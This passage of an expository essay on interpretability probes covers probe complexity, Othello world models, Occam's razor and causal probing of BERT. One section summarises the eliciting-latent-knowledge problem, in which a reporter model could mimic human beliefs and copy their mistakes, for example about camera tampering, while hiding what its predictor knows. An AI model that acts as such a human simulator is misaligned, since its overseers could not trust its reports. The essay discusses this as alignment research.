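|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.204 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units |
| 1% | 0.208 | MLP, 50 hidden units |
| 2% | 0.216 | Linear, full rank |
| 15% | 0.320 | Linear, rank 2 |

Choi and colleagues generally recommend reporting the result for a range of tolerances instead of choosing one. In this example, the full-rank linear probe is the choice for every τ from 1.5% to just under 13.75%, so researchers with different views about an acceptable loss would agree on it. They would also have to agree on how to rank the probes by complexity. If they measured complexity by accuracy on shuffled labels, and a heavily regularised MLP memorised less than the full-rank linear probe, they could end up selecting the MLP with the same losses and tolerance.

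## Is a simpler probe more likely to report what the model represents?

Researchers who want to learn what a model represents give three arguments for accepting lower accuracy in exchange for a simpler probe. The first is that a weak probe cannot compute the property by itself, so it must find the property in the representation. The second is that a good probe reads activations the way the model's next component does, which many researchers assume is linear. The third is that Occam's razor favours the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Each argument relies on a premise that is true for only some models and properties.

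### Can a weak probe compute the property itself?

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema gave an early version of this argument in 2018. As Belinkov reports, they thought a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. When a probe outputs a property correctly, either the model computed the property or the probe did.
2. A linear probe is too weak to compute the property.
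3. Therefore, when a linear probe succeeds, the model computed the property.

Whether the second statement is true depends on the property. A linear probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and many properties can be roughly predicted that way. Suppose a model only records which words occur in a film review. A linear probe can give "delightful" a positive weight and "dull" a negative one, add up the weights, and predict the reviewer's opinion fairly well, even though the model has computed nothing about the review as a whole.

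Linear probes also become more powerful as vectors get longer. With 768 activations, a linear probe can fit every possible assignment of two labels to 769 vectors, unless the vectors line up in a special way. It can fit half of all possible assignments to 1,538 vectors. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 4,096-number vectors, these numbers rise to 4,097 and 8,194. Testing on held-out sentences exposes this memorising only if the new vectors differ enough from the training vectors. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes could predict most of the random labels in their control task because words recur across sentences.

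A property can also become linearly readable by accident, which the first statement leaves out. In the invented model from earlier, the activations a and b have the same sign when the subject is singular, and no linear probe can detect this. Suppose the next layer contains two units that compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). Their sum is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer is always right. The layer doesn't need training for this, because a linear probe could almost certainly do the same with a hundred such units that have random weights. The information comes from the representation, but the model never learned to compute the property and may not use it.

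### What can a powerful map find in an untrained network?

There is better evidence for the related claim that success with a very powerful probe tells us little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied this problem in causal abstraction, a method that changes a network's activations and checks the effect on its output. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might be following, then tests it like this:

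1. Apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations of one layer.
2. Choose a part of the result that is supposed to hold one variable of the algorithm, and replace it with the same part from another input.
3. Reverse the map and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm would produce if that variable had been swapped.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of matching outputs, and the researcher trains the alignment map to maximize it. The map can be linear or a neural network of any size, so the researcher faces the same choice as with a probe.

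Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no two of them produce the same activations in any layer, and that every output can be reached from every layer. The network must also have enough suitably ordered neurons to hold the algorithm's variables. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and that map may depend on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, so their experiments are better evidence of whether researchers would find such maps in practice.

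In one experiment, a small MLP received four vectors and had to decide whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer for the algorithms that compute these equalities, which suggests that the network holds the variables in earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing gives 50%. For an algorithm that copies the first vector into a variable, however, every map stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

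Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is named first or second. On models with random weights, the nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task, but the map also fitted the algorithm to the two smaller models, though less accurately.

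These results show that a powerful map can supply computation that the model lacks, but they do not rule out that a linear map can do so too. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own, which makes it look more trustworthy than the nonlinear map. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that it too may "learn the task". They say they are inclined to believe the linear account here but cannot justify this formally.

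They also found a check that does not depend on simplicity, which is to test the map on sentences containing names that were absent from training. The nonlinear map's accuracy on these sentences was low. Ordinary held-out sentences, which reused the training names, had not revealed the problem. How far a map generalises may therefore be more informative than its number of layers, provided the test inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way.

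### Should a probe read as the next component reads?

The argument from readout starts with the model instead of the probe:

1. A model can use only the information that its later components can extract.
2. Those components extract information linearly.
3. Therefore, a linear probe shows what information the model can use.

The second statement is most plausible at the end of a network. Many language models produce their predictions by multiplying the last vector by a matrix and applying softmax, so a linear probe on that vector has the same form as the model's own output step. The case for earlier layers is weaker. Each unit in an MLP layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear probe can read a property, a single unit could respond to it. Neuroscientists have made the same argument about one brain region using information from another. However, Ivanova and colleagues point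 out that many computations in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, are nonlinear, so a linear probe can underestimate what the next region can use.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general rule that a probe used to measure how much information a component could extract should have the same architecture as that component. The probe for a linear output layer should therefore be linear, but other components may require a different architecture.

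They applied the rule to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. For every pair of words i and j, an attention head computes a score from their vectors:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the vectors, and K and Q are the head's learned matrices. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Pimentel and colleagues built a probe with the same form and size but trained new matrices K and Q to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. The probe calculates the probability of a tree by multiplying the weights of all the links between words in that tree, then dividing by the sum of the same product over every possible tree.

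They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The table shows the most information that the probe could extract from any layer.

| Model | Best layer | Information extracted (bits) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe did not achieve this on an untrained network with BERT's architecture, and the same was true in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. Training had therefore made the trees easier for an attention head to extract. Pimentel and colleagues also tested a more restricted probe with K equal to Q, as in several earlier studies. It extracted at most 23 bits in English, so a probe simpler than an attention head underestimated what the head could use by about 5 bits.

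The rule has an advantage over a general preference for simplicity because it derives the probe's limit from the model. But it does not identify what the model does. An attention head can compute many functions of its input, and the probe finds the one that best predicts the labels, which may not be the one the model learned. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the newly trained weights with those of BERT's own attention heads, no head produced attention weights that closely resembled a grammatical tree. The heads may each have computed part of the tree, or they may not have used the trees at all.

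The same problem arises in the invented model with activations a, b and c. If the next component is an MLP, following the rule means using an MLP probe. The most accurate MLP probe compares a and b, even if the model's MLP uses only c.

Following the rule does not always lead to a simple probe either. Every layer of BERT passes its vectors through an MLP block, which has 3,072 hidden units in the smaller published version. A probe that mirrors this block would be about three times as wide as the 1,000-unit probes that memorised more than 90% of Hewitt and Liang's random part-of-speech labels. Attention heads, other MLP blocks and the output layer can also use information that an earlier layer produced, so a researcher has to decide which of these components the probe should imitate.

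Evidence is mixed on whether models use the properties that probes read most easily. Belinkov describes a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with a shorter description length were more likely to guide a model's predictions. But he also describes a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues, who retrained a model on the probing task and found that the layers where probes read the property best were not always the ones that mattered most for learning the task.

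### When the description makes the probe complex

The complexity of a successful probe also depends on how the researcher describes the property. Studies of the board game Othello are the clearest example. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over discs of the opposite colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network to continue lists of legal moves. The network was never shown the board, so to test whether it tracked the board anyway, its developers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, and changing the network's activations so that the probes detected a different board state could change the moves it predicted.

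A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) kept the probes linear and changed the labels to record whether each square held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours"), or no disc. These probes worked, and adding or subtracting vectors was enough to control the network's behaviour. The earlier results therefore did not show that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes with these labels rose from 90.8% at the earliest layer to 99.5% at the last three.

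A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 for a disc that belongs to that player and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour of the disc is

colour = m × r

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m and r in separate activations, a linear probe can read r but not the colour, for the same reason that it cannot compare the signs of a and b. An MLP can read both. On positions where black is about to move, m is always +1, so a linear probe trained only on those positions could read the colour too. The network and its activations are the same in each case, and only the labels or the choice of positions has changed.

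With the original labels, a researcher who insisted on linear probes would therefore have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board. An MLP probe would have corrected that mistake, but the researcher might then have believed that the network represents discs as black and white. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. When a linear probe fails, this is a reason to try other descriptions of the property before deciding that it is missing or stored nonlinearly. A researcher who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that works by chance, so the successful description should be tested on new data.

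Othello also shows when a weak probe's success is good evidence that the model represents a property. To work out the board from the moves alone, a probe would have to replay the game and turn over the right discs after each move, and it is hard to see how a linear probe could do this. By contrast, a probe can often look up a part of speech from the identity of the word. A linear probe's success is therefore stronger evidence when the label is harder for the probe to compute from the input on its own. Even in Othello, however, it is uncertain how hard this is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports the surprising result that linear probes also succeeded on a network with a single layer.

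In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models' learned features were very similar, so the original result was probably not specific to one small network.

### Does Occam's razor favour the simpler probe?

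Applied to probes, Occam's razor gives this argument:

1. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true.
2. A simpler probe corresponds to a simpler hypothesis about what the model represents.
3. Therefore, when two probes predict the labels equally well, the simpler one is more likely to report the encoded values.

The first statement is controversial among philosophers. Sober's *Parsimony* calls it a central puzzle how simplicity could bear on whether a theory is true or would make accurate predictions. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, offered an answer for prediction. They drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data:

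estimated score = log-likelihood on the data used for fitting − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits. Each additional parameter lets the model fit some of the sample's noise, which will be different in the next sample. The subtraction corrects for this on average. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls the result "quite a revelation" for philosophers, who had mostly treated simplicity as an obscure notion that required great insight to apply.

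For example, the MLP probe described earlier has about 196,000 more parameters than the linear probe, so Akaike's formula favours it only if it reduces the total loss by more than about 196,000 nats. This is impossible with 1,000 labelled sentences, because a probe that always gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability has a total loss of only 693 nats. With ten million sentences, an improvement of 0.02 nats per sentence would be enough. (Akaike's derivation assumes far more data than parameters, so the first calculation only illustrates the direction of the effect.) As the data grow, the formula allows more complex probes, which is appropriate if the aim is prediction.

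A simple model can predict better than a complex one even when we know that the truth is complex. With a small sample, a straight line may predict better than a curve of the correct shape, because there are too few data to estimate the curve accurately. The line's predictive success is therefore no reason to believe that it describes the process behind the data. A researcher with plenty of held-out labels can also measure predictive accuracy directly, and so has little need for Occam's razor.

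The second statement mixes up different kinds of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes positing fewer entities or processes from having fewer adjustable parameters. A linear probe has few parameters, but to explain its success we usually suppose that the model computed the subject's number and stored it along one direction. An MLP could succeed even if the model only retained the words. If we count what each explanation posits inside the model, the razor favours the explanation that the model only retained the words.

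A Bayesian version of the argument fails for a related reason. A researcher can give simple probes a higher prior probability and update it using the labels, as Immer and colleagues did. The researcher can then judge which probe best predicts labels from vectors. To draw a conclusion about encoded values, they must also assume something about how the labels relate to those values.

Take the earlier example of a model that encodes the wrong number for 50 of 1,000 sentences, where one probe reports every encoded value and another agrees with every label. Suppose the researcher knows that the model is wrong 5% of the time and treats errors as equally likely in every sentence. If a probe reports the encoded values, each label that agrees with it has a probability of 0.95, and each label that disagrees has a probability of 0.05. The cost in bits is then

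faithful probe: 950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 ≈ 286

label-predicting probe: 1,000 × 0.074 = 74

The wrong probe fits the labels better by 212 bits. A preference for simplicity would lead us to choose the faithful probe only if it were more than 212 bits simpler. With 10,000 sentences, it would have to be more than 2,120 bits simpler.

Better evidence about where the model makes mistakes can remove this bias, but a preference for simpler probes does not provide that evidence. Suppose all 50 errors fall among 100 sentences with a misleading noun before the verb, and the researcher knows that the model is wrong on half of these sentences and never wrong on the rest of the data. Each of the 100 labels then has a probability of 0.5 under either probe, so the labels take 100 bits to encode with both probes and give no reason to choose one over the other. A preference for simplicity would decide between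 the probes only in that case.

### Translating what the model knows or predicting what a person would say

A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong probe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates how with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To forecast that video, the predictor must in some sense take account of the tampering.

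A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It plays the role of a probe. Its developers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, and two kinds of reporter would do well:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

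In every training case that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answer and have the same loss. They differ in cases where a person would be fooled. If people make mistakes in some training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes. The human simulator corresponds to the probe in the example above that agrees with every label.

Whether a penalty on complexity favours the translator over the human simulator depends on how closely the predictor's concepts match ours. Looking up an answer seems easier than imitating a person, but the translator may also have to convert the answer into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that records what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator has to search the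 positions and convert the result. In a room divided into 100 positions along each side, there are a million to check. This search is slow to run but short to describe. If the predictor were less regular, the translator would also need a longer description. The more detailed the predictor, the more work the translator may have to do. The human simulator needs only the actions, the video and a model of human reasoning, and that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes.

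If a predictor is complicated enough, a penalty on complexity or computing time may select the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* likewise discuss cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. This possibility comes from reasoning about an imagined system, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The researchers deliberately look for worst cases and reject a method if they find a single plausible failure.

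Christiano and colleagues also considered other penalties. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, whereas a simulator would work with any predictor that produces videos in the same format. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a dishonest reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like and answer nonsensically with any other, which would be easy if the predictor were simple to describe. Developers could also compare answers across two nearly identical situations, one where tampering is obvious and one where it is hidden. But a sufficiently capable reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent without making them true. They did not think the problem hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

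For a familiar property, choosing the simpler probe may well favour the translator, which reads the model's own representation. If BERT stores a subject's number in one direction, a probe can read that direction more easily than it can analyse the sentence. In Othello, reading "mine" or "yours" from the model is far simpler than replaying the game. The risk that a simple probe will instead infer the label from the input is greatest when that inference is easy and the model's own concept differs from the label. Researchers often cannot tell in advance whether this is so.

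### Letting the research goal set the limit

Ivanova and colleagues reject the search for one correct level of complexity. They argue that the purpose of a study should determine how flexible its probe may be, and they consider five purposes:

| Research goal | Complexity that the goal permits |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property can be predicted at all | Unlimited |
| Compare two sets of properties as descriptions of the activations | Unlimited, if the sets are comparable |
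| Find activations to change in a causal experiment | No theoretical limit |
| Find out whether later components could use a property | The same as those components |
| Discover how a representation is organised | Whatever form the hypothesis specifies |

To compare sets of properties, they recommend reversing the probe so that it predicts activations from properties. Even if two sets are equally easy to predict from a network's activations, the one that explains more of the variation in those activations is probably closer to what the network represents. The comparison has to be fair, though, because a list of every letter in a sentence would predict activations better than a list of grammatical labels simply by containing more detail.

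When researchers want to discover how a representation is organised, the form of the probe determines which hypothesis they test. A linear probe tests whether the network arranges its vectors so that a flat boundary separates singular from plural. Success is interesting because nothing in a highly nonlinear network guarantees such a boundary. A linear probe is therefore the right choice for this question, whether or not simpler probes are generally more likely to show what a model represents.

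Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically shown that simple probes find the features a network uses, though researchers running causal experiments might expect them to. Their list of goals for probing does not include reporting the encoded value for each input. The closest goals are running causal experiments and finding out what later components could use, and neither sets a level of probe complexity that would guarantee faithful reports of that value.

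Sutter and colleagues give similar advice for alignment maps. If there is good reason to believe a model stores a feature linearly, a linear map may be best. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case, with no principle for choosing the right balance.

Publications from 2026 also treat simplicity as insufficient. Barez and colleagues accept probing only as evidence that information is present, and they list the idea that models represent features linearly among the field's core hypotheses. Sion (2026) presents a framework for studying whether language models represent options they do not choose. That paper, *Before the Choice*, states that a probe's simplicity alone is not a sufficient basis for inference. Sion asks researchers to define the property clearly and to record activations at a stated point before the model answers. Sion also asks them to check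 that the probe responds when the property changes, rule out other ways of working out the answer, and confirm that the probe can detect a property known to be present.

In Sion's experiments, a low-rank probe scored 2.0% on a test of matched pairs, while a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. In a later exploratory test, a probe could identify the unchosen option by recognising the chosen one and ruling it out. Limiting the probe's rank would not prevent this, so Sion redesigned the task to make elimination useless. Accuracy was then 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

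## How were probes chosen to check interventions on BERT?

Some researchers need a faithful probe to check whether their edits to a model's activations worked. Suppose a researcher changes BERT's vector for "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" so that it encodes a plural subject, then lets BERT finish its computation. If BERT then gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks", it probably uses the encoded number to choose the verb. If it still gives "locks" the higher probability, either BERT does not use the number or the edit failed to change it. Canby and colleagues developed a way to tell these explanations apart in a paper first posted in 2024 and published in December 2025. Their method required choosing a probe, and their reasons for the choice changed between versions of the paper.

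### What the interventions were meant to change

Editing activations in this way is called causal probing. Canby and colleagues tracked two properties of each sentence. One was the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural), which determines the verb's form. The other was the number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys", when that noun is not the subject. A good intervention changes the subject's number without changing the other noun's.

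They compared six methods, all of which start from a probe:

- INLP is the repeated removal of linear probes' directions that Kumar and colleagues tested. RLACE also removes linear directions, but finds them through a contest between a classifier and the removal step.
- AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP. It pushes each vector across their boundaries to the opposite value instead of removing the directions.
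- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train an MLP probe and follow its gradient until it outputs the desired value. No activation may move by more than a set amount, ε.

The probe used in an intervention is a poor measure of the intervention's effect, because the intervention was designed to change that probe's output. Canby and colleagues therefore trained validation probes that were not used in the intervention. They applied each validation probe to BERT's vector before and after the intervention to get a probability for each value of a property. They interpreted this probability as how strongly the vector encodes that value.

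### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Completeness measures how fully an intervention changed the target property. It compares the validation probe's output, P̂, with the output that a perfect intervention should produce, P*:

completeness = 1 − TV(P̂, P*)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the goal is "plural", P* gives "plural" a probability of 1. If a validation probe gives it 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

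For methods that remove a property, P* gives all k values the same probability, and the distance is rescaled so that scores still run from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(P̂, P*)

For a property with two values, if the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, its output is at a distance of 0.4 from an even split, and completeness is only 0.2.

Intervention selectivity measures how little the other property changed. (It is unrelated to control-task selectivity.) It compares the validation probe's output for that property before and after the intervention:

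selectivity = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

Here m is the largest possible distance from P_before. If the probability that "keys" is plural drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.75 has a reliability of 0.82. Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity, but reliability is only about 0.02 if the validation probe assigns the target value a probability of 0.01. All three scores depend on the validation probes, so errors in those probes carry over into the evaluation of the intervention.

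### How they selected the validation probes

The sentences came from a collection of more than a million that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg took from Wikipedia in 2016. Canby and colleagues used 40% of them to train validation probes, another 40% to train the probes inside the interventions, and the remaining 20% for testing.

Plural subjects are followed by plural nouns more often than singular subjects are, so a probe for one property might partly rely on the other, as Kumar and colleagues had warned. A validation probe that confused the two would be useless for measuring selectivity. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on the largest random subset in which the two properties were independent and each kept its original proportions. They made the properties independent in the same way in the validation sets used for selection.

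The counts they give for the test set can illustrate what this involves. About 50,000 test sentences have a noun of the relevant kind before the verb. Applying the rule to them would keep roughly 39,000:

| Subject | Noun before the verb | Sentences available | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 31,000 | 22,800 |
| Singular | Plural | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Plural | Singular | 10,000 | 8,900 |
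| Plural | Plural | 4,000 | 1,900 |

Before subsampling, the noun is plural after 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. Afterwards, it is plural 18% of the time in both groups, so the subject's number no longer helps to predict the noun's. Canby and colleagues left the correlation in the data for the interventional probes to see what damage it did, because researchers often cannot remove it in practice.

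The researchers trained linear probes and MLPs for each layer and property. They tried 36 MLP configurations, combining one, two or three layers, widths of 64, 256, 512 or 1,024 units, and three learning rates. Each trained for eight passes through the data. They kept the probe with the highest validation accuracy, which was always an MLP. In BERT's final layer, the selected probes had a test accuracy of 99.4% for the subject's number and 88.4% for the other noun's.

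Always answering "singular" would nearly match the second figure, because 81.5% of those nouns in the test set are singular. BERT may represent the noun's number only weakly at the masked position by the final layer, since the verb does not depend on it, or the probe may have failed to extract it. Selectivity depends on this probe, so it is probably the less trustworthy of the reliability score's two components.

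### From oracle probes to validation probes

An earlier version of the paper, which covered only BERT, called the probes used to check interventions "oracle probes". An oracle probe would read whatever value BERT represents, so it would be a reference probe. Nobody has one, so Canby and colleagues approximated it with the strongest probe they could train, which they expected to be best at recognising BERT's representation. They based this choice on the mutual-information argument, which does not extend to encoded values.

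The later name, "validation probe", implies less, and the justification also changed. Canby and colleagues now report that linear and MLP probes with a range of hyperparameters gave similar results, and say they therefore default to the most accurate one. This argument is better because it relies on something they checked. If the conclusions about interventions are the same whichever probe is used, a reader need not believe that the MLP is close to an oracle. But the selection rule has not changed, and the new argument supports it only to the extent that the probes' results agree.

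### What changed with linear validation probes

The BERT-only version reports scores for the final layer, measured with MLP validation probes. Canby and colleagues edited only this layer so that no later attention layer could recover the subject's number from the vectors of other words.

AlterRep had the highest reliability, 0.83, and a completeness of 1.0, which together imply a selectivity of about 0.72. The three gradient methods could also reach full completeness, but they disturbed the other noun's number much more, and their reliability never exceeded 0.55. INLP had a reliability of 0.46 and a completeness of 0.35, which means that after the removal, the validation probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 0.82.

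Canby and colleagues repeated the evaluation with linear validation probes, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The scores for the gradient methods hardly changed, while AlterRep's selectivity fell. INLP and RLACE became more complete and less selective, so their reliability rose marginally.

These changes make sense. INLP removes directions that linear probes can use, so a linear validation probe has less left to detect, but an MLP may still recover the number from a nonlinear combination of activations. Whether the removal was complete depends on whether BERT could use that combination too. It might, because its output head has one nonlinear layer before the final scores, so a linear probe could overstate how complete the removal was. An MLP with three wide layers could instead understate it by detecting traces that the output head never uses.

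The published version extends the study to every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For BERT and Pythia-160M, linear and MLP validation probes again gave similar scores and a very similar ranking of the methods. However, AlterRep's lead over the gradient methods in BERT's later layers was smaller with linear validation probes.

MLP validation probes might favour the gradient methods, which also use MLPs to edit the vectors. But the ranking of methods barely changed with linear validation probes, so Canby and colleagues think the shared architecture is unlikely to explain the gap between linear and nonlinear interventions.

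The choice of model and layer mattered much more than the choice of validation probe. In the BERT-only version, AlterRep's success seemed to support Hewitt and Liang's preference for linear probes. But Canby and colleagues also suggested that the final layer might be more linear than the others. After testing more models and layers, they concluded in 2025 that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

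### They selected on labels but wanted encoded values

Canby and colleagues want a probe to report the value BERT encodes, even when that value is wrong, but selecting probes by validation accuracy penalises them for reporting wrong values. This may have done little harm here, because BERT preferred the correct verb in 98.62% of sentences. Suppose BERT encodes the wrong subject number in exactly the 1.38% of sentences where it prefers the wrong verb. A faithful probe would then have an accuracy of 98.62%. The selected probe's accuracy was 99.4%, so it must report the correct number where BERT encodes the wrong one in at least 0.78% of sentences. Its fidelity would be between 98.0% and 99.2%, which is high enough to compare interventions whose reliability scores differ by 0.3.

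The supposition could be wrong, though. BERT might encode the wrong grammatical number and still predict the right verb, for example from learned associations between certain words and the verb forms that usually follow them. Wrong encoded values would then be more common than wrong verbs.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate on the sentences that matter most. Researchers tell the two properties apart using sentences in which the noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, and only about 15,000 of the 305,000 test sentences are of this kind. An overall error rate of 1.38% is about 4,200 sentences. If all of these errors fell among the 15,000, BERT would be wrong on 28% of them. This is the worst case, but the overall accuracy does not rule it out. Reporting the validation probe's agreement with BERT's verb choice on these sentences alone would be more informative.

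Even this rough check is unavailable for the other noun's number. The correct verb doesn't depend on that number, so BERT's success at choosing verbs doesn't indicate how often BERT encodes it correctly.

### They selected on ordinary vectors but used edited ones

Validation accuracy measures how well a probe performs on vectors that BERT produces from real sentences. Canby and colleagues then applied the selected probes to vectors that an intervention had changed, which might be unlike any BERT would produce. Two probes with the same accuracy on ordinary vectors can make completely different predictions on the changed ones, and no labels exist to check which probe is right.

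The gradient methods come from research on adversarial attacks, which fool a classifier by changing many inputs slightly. Suppose a probe's weights have an average size of 0.05. Moving each of BERT's 768 activations by 0.2 in the most damaging direction changes the probe's score by about 7.7, enough to take it from 99% confidence in "singular" to about 96% confidence in "plural". Attacks designed for one classifier often fool another trained on similar data, so an intervention might appear successful on a validation probe when it has only exploited a weakness that both probes share.

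For most methods and settings, interventions with higher completeness also lowered BERT's accuracy on the verb task more, as we would expect if they had changed a value that BERT uses. But the gradient methods lowered accuracy the most only when ε was raised past the point of highest reliability, where selectivity was much lower. A large enough disturbance will harm any network's performance, so part of the effect may be unrelated to grammatical number. Canby and colleagues say they do not claim that BERT necessarily uses its representation of the subject's number to perform the task.

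### Their reply about removed properties

Removal methods scored much worse than methods that substitute another value, and Canby and colleagues considered whether their probes were to blame. INLP had a reliability of 0.46 and AlterRep 0.83, although both use exactly the same classifiers.

They argue that the low scores come from the idea of removal itself, which has no counterpart in language, and not from a flaw in INLP or RLACE specifically. Changing the subject of "The girl with the keys [MASK] the door" from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "girl" with "girls", and BERT has processed many sentences like that. No English noun corresponds to a subject whose number has been removed, so a validation probe has never been trained on anything like the resulting vector.

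Canby and colleagues also defend using an even split as the target for removal. They would expect a probe to assign equal probability to both values when a vector contains no evidence about number. A new probe trained on such vectors would instead learn to output the overall proportions of the labels, because this gives the lowest loss. But in causal probing neither BERT nor the validation probe is trained on edited vectors, so they see no reason to expect those proportions.

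Nothing in the training makes a probe give singular and plural equal probability when it finds no evidence of number. About 70% of the subjects are singular, and subsampling preserved that proportion. If a validation probe predicted 70% singular when it found no evidence, a perfect removal would have a completeness of only 0.60. The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly reflect how the probes behave when a vector contains no information about number.

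The explanation is plausible, but it implies that a probe selected on ordinary vectors may be unreliable on edited ones. This problem is hard to limit to removal methods. Even if a sentence with "girls" exists, a vector that AlterRep has pushed far across several boundaries may not resemble BERT's vector for that word. If unfamiliar vectors can make completeness too low for one group of methods, they may make it too high for another.

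### Could linear and MLP probes share an error?

Linear and MLP probes have different weaknesses, so the results of both are more credible when they agree. Their agreement is evidence that the results do not depend on nonlinear combinations of activations.

But Canby and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same vectors and labels, and used labels to select both. Suppose a model stores two copies of the subject's number, one that it uses to choose the verb and one that it never uses. If the unused copy is stronger and easier to read, both probes would learn to read that one. An intervention that flipped only the copy in use would then change every verb, yet its completeness would be near zero with either probe. An intervention that flipped only the unused copy would have a completeness near one without changing any verbs.

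The observed link between completeness and task accuracy suggests that BERT was not such an extreme case, but milder errors are still possible. Both probes might infer the correct label in some sentences where BERT encodes the wrong value. They might also use a third property that correlates with the subject's number, since the subsampling removed only the correlation with the noun before the verb.

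The probes' agreement on the order of the interventions is also weak evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. If both probes overestimated every method's completeness by a similar amount, the order would not change. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about which intervention works better than about whether AlterRep changed the encoded number completely.

### The same checks on newer models

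*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies this framework to Llama 3 and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its researchers worried that a probe "imposes its own classification boundary" on a vector, which may differ from the one the model uses. They proposed an intervention, HDMI, that needs no probe. For a singular subject, it finds the change that most increases the score of the plural verb minus the score of the singular verb:

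margin = score("lock") − score("locks")

In the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two output weight vectors the model uses to score these words. HDMI takes several small steps along it.

The evaluation still uses validation probes. The researchers trained them on a separate part of the data, subsampled so that the two properties were approximately independent, and never on edited vectors. On the Wikipedia sentences, the results were as follows:

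| Intervention | Llama 3: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
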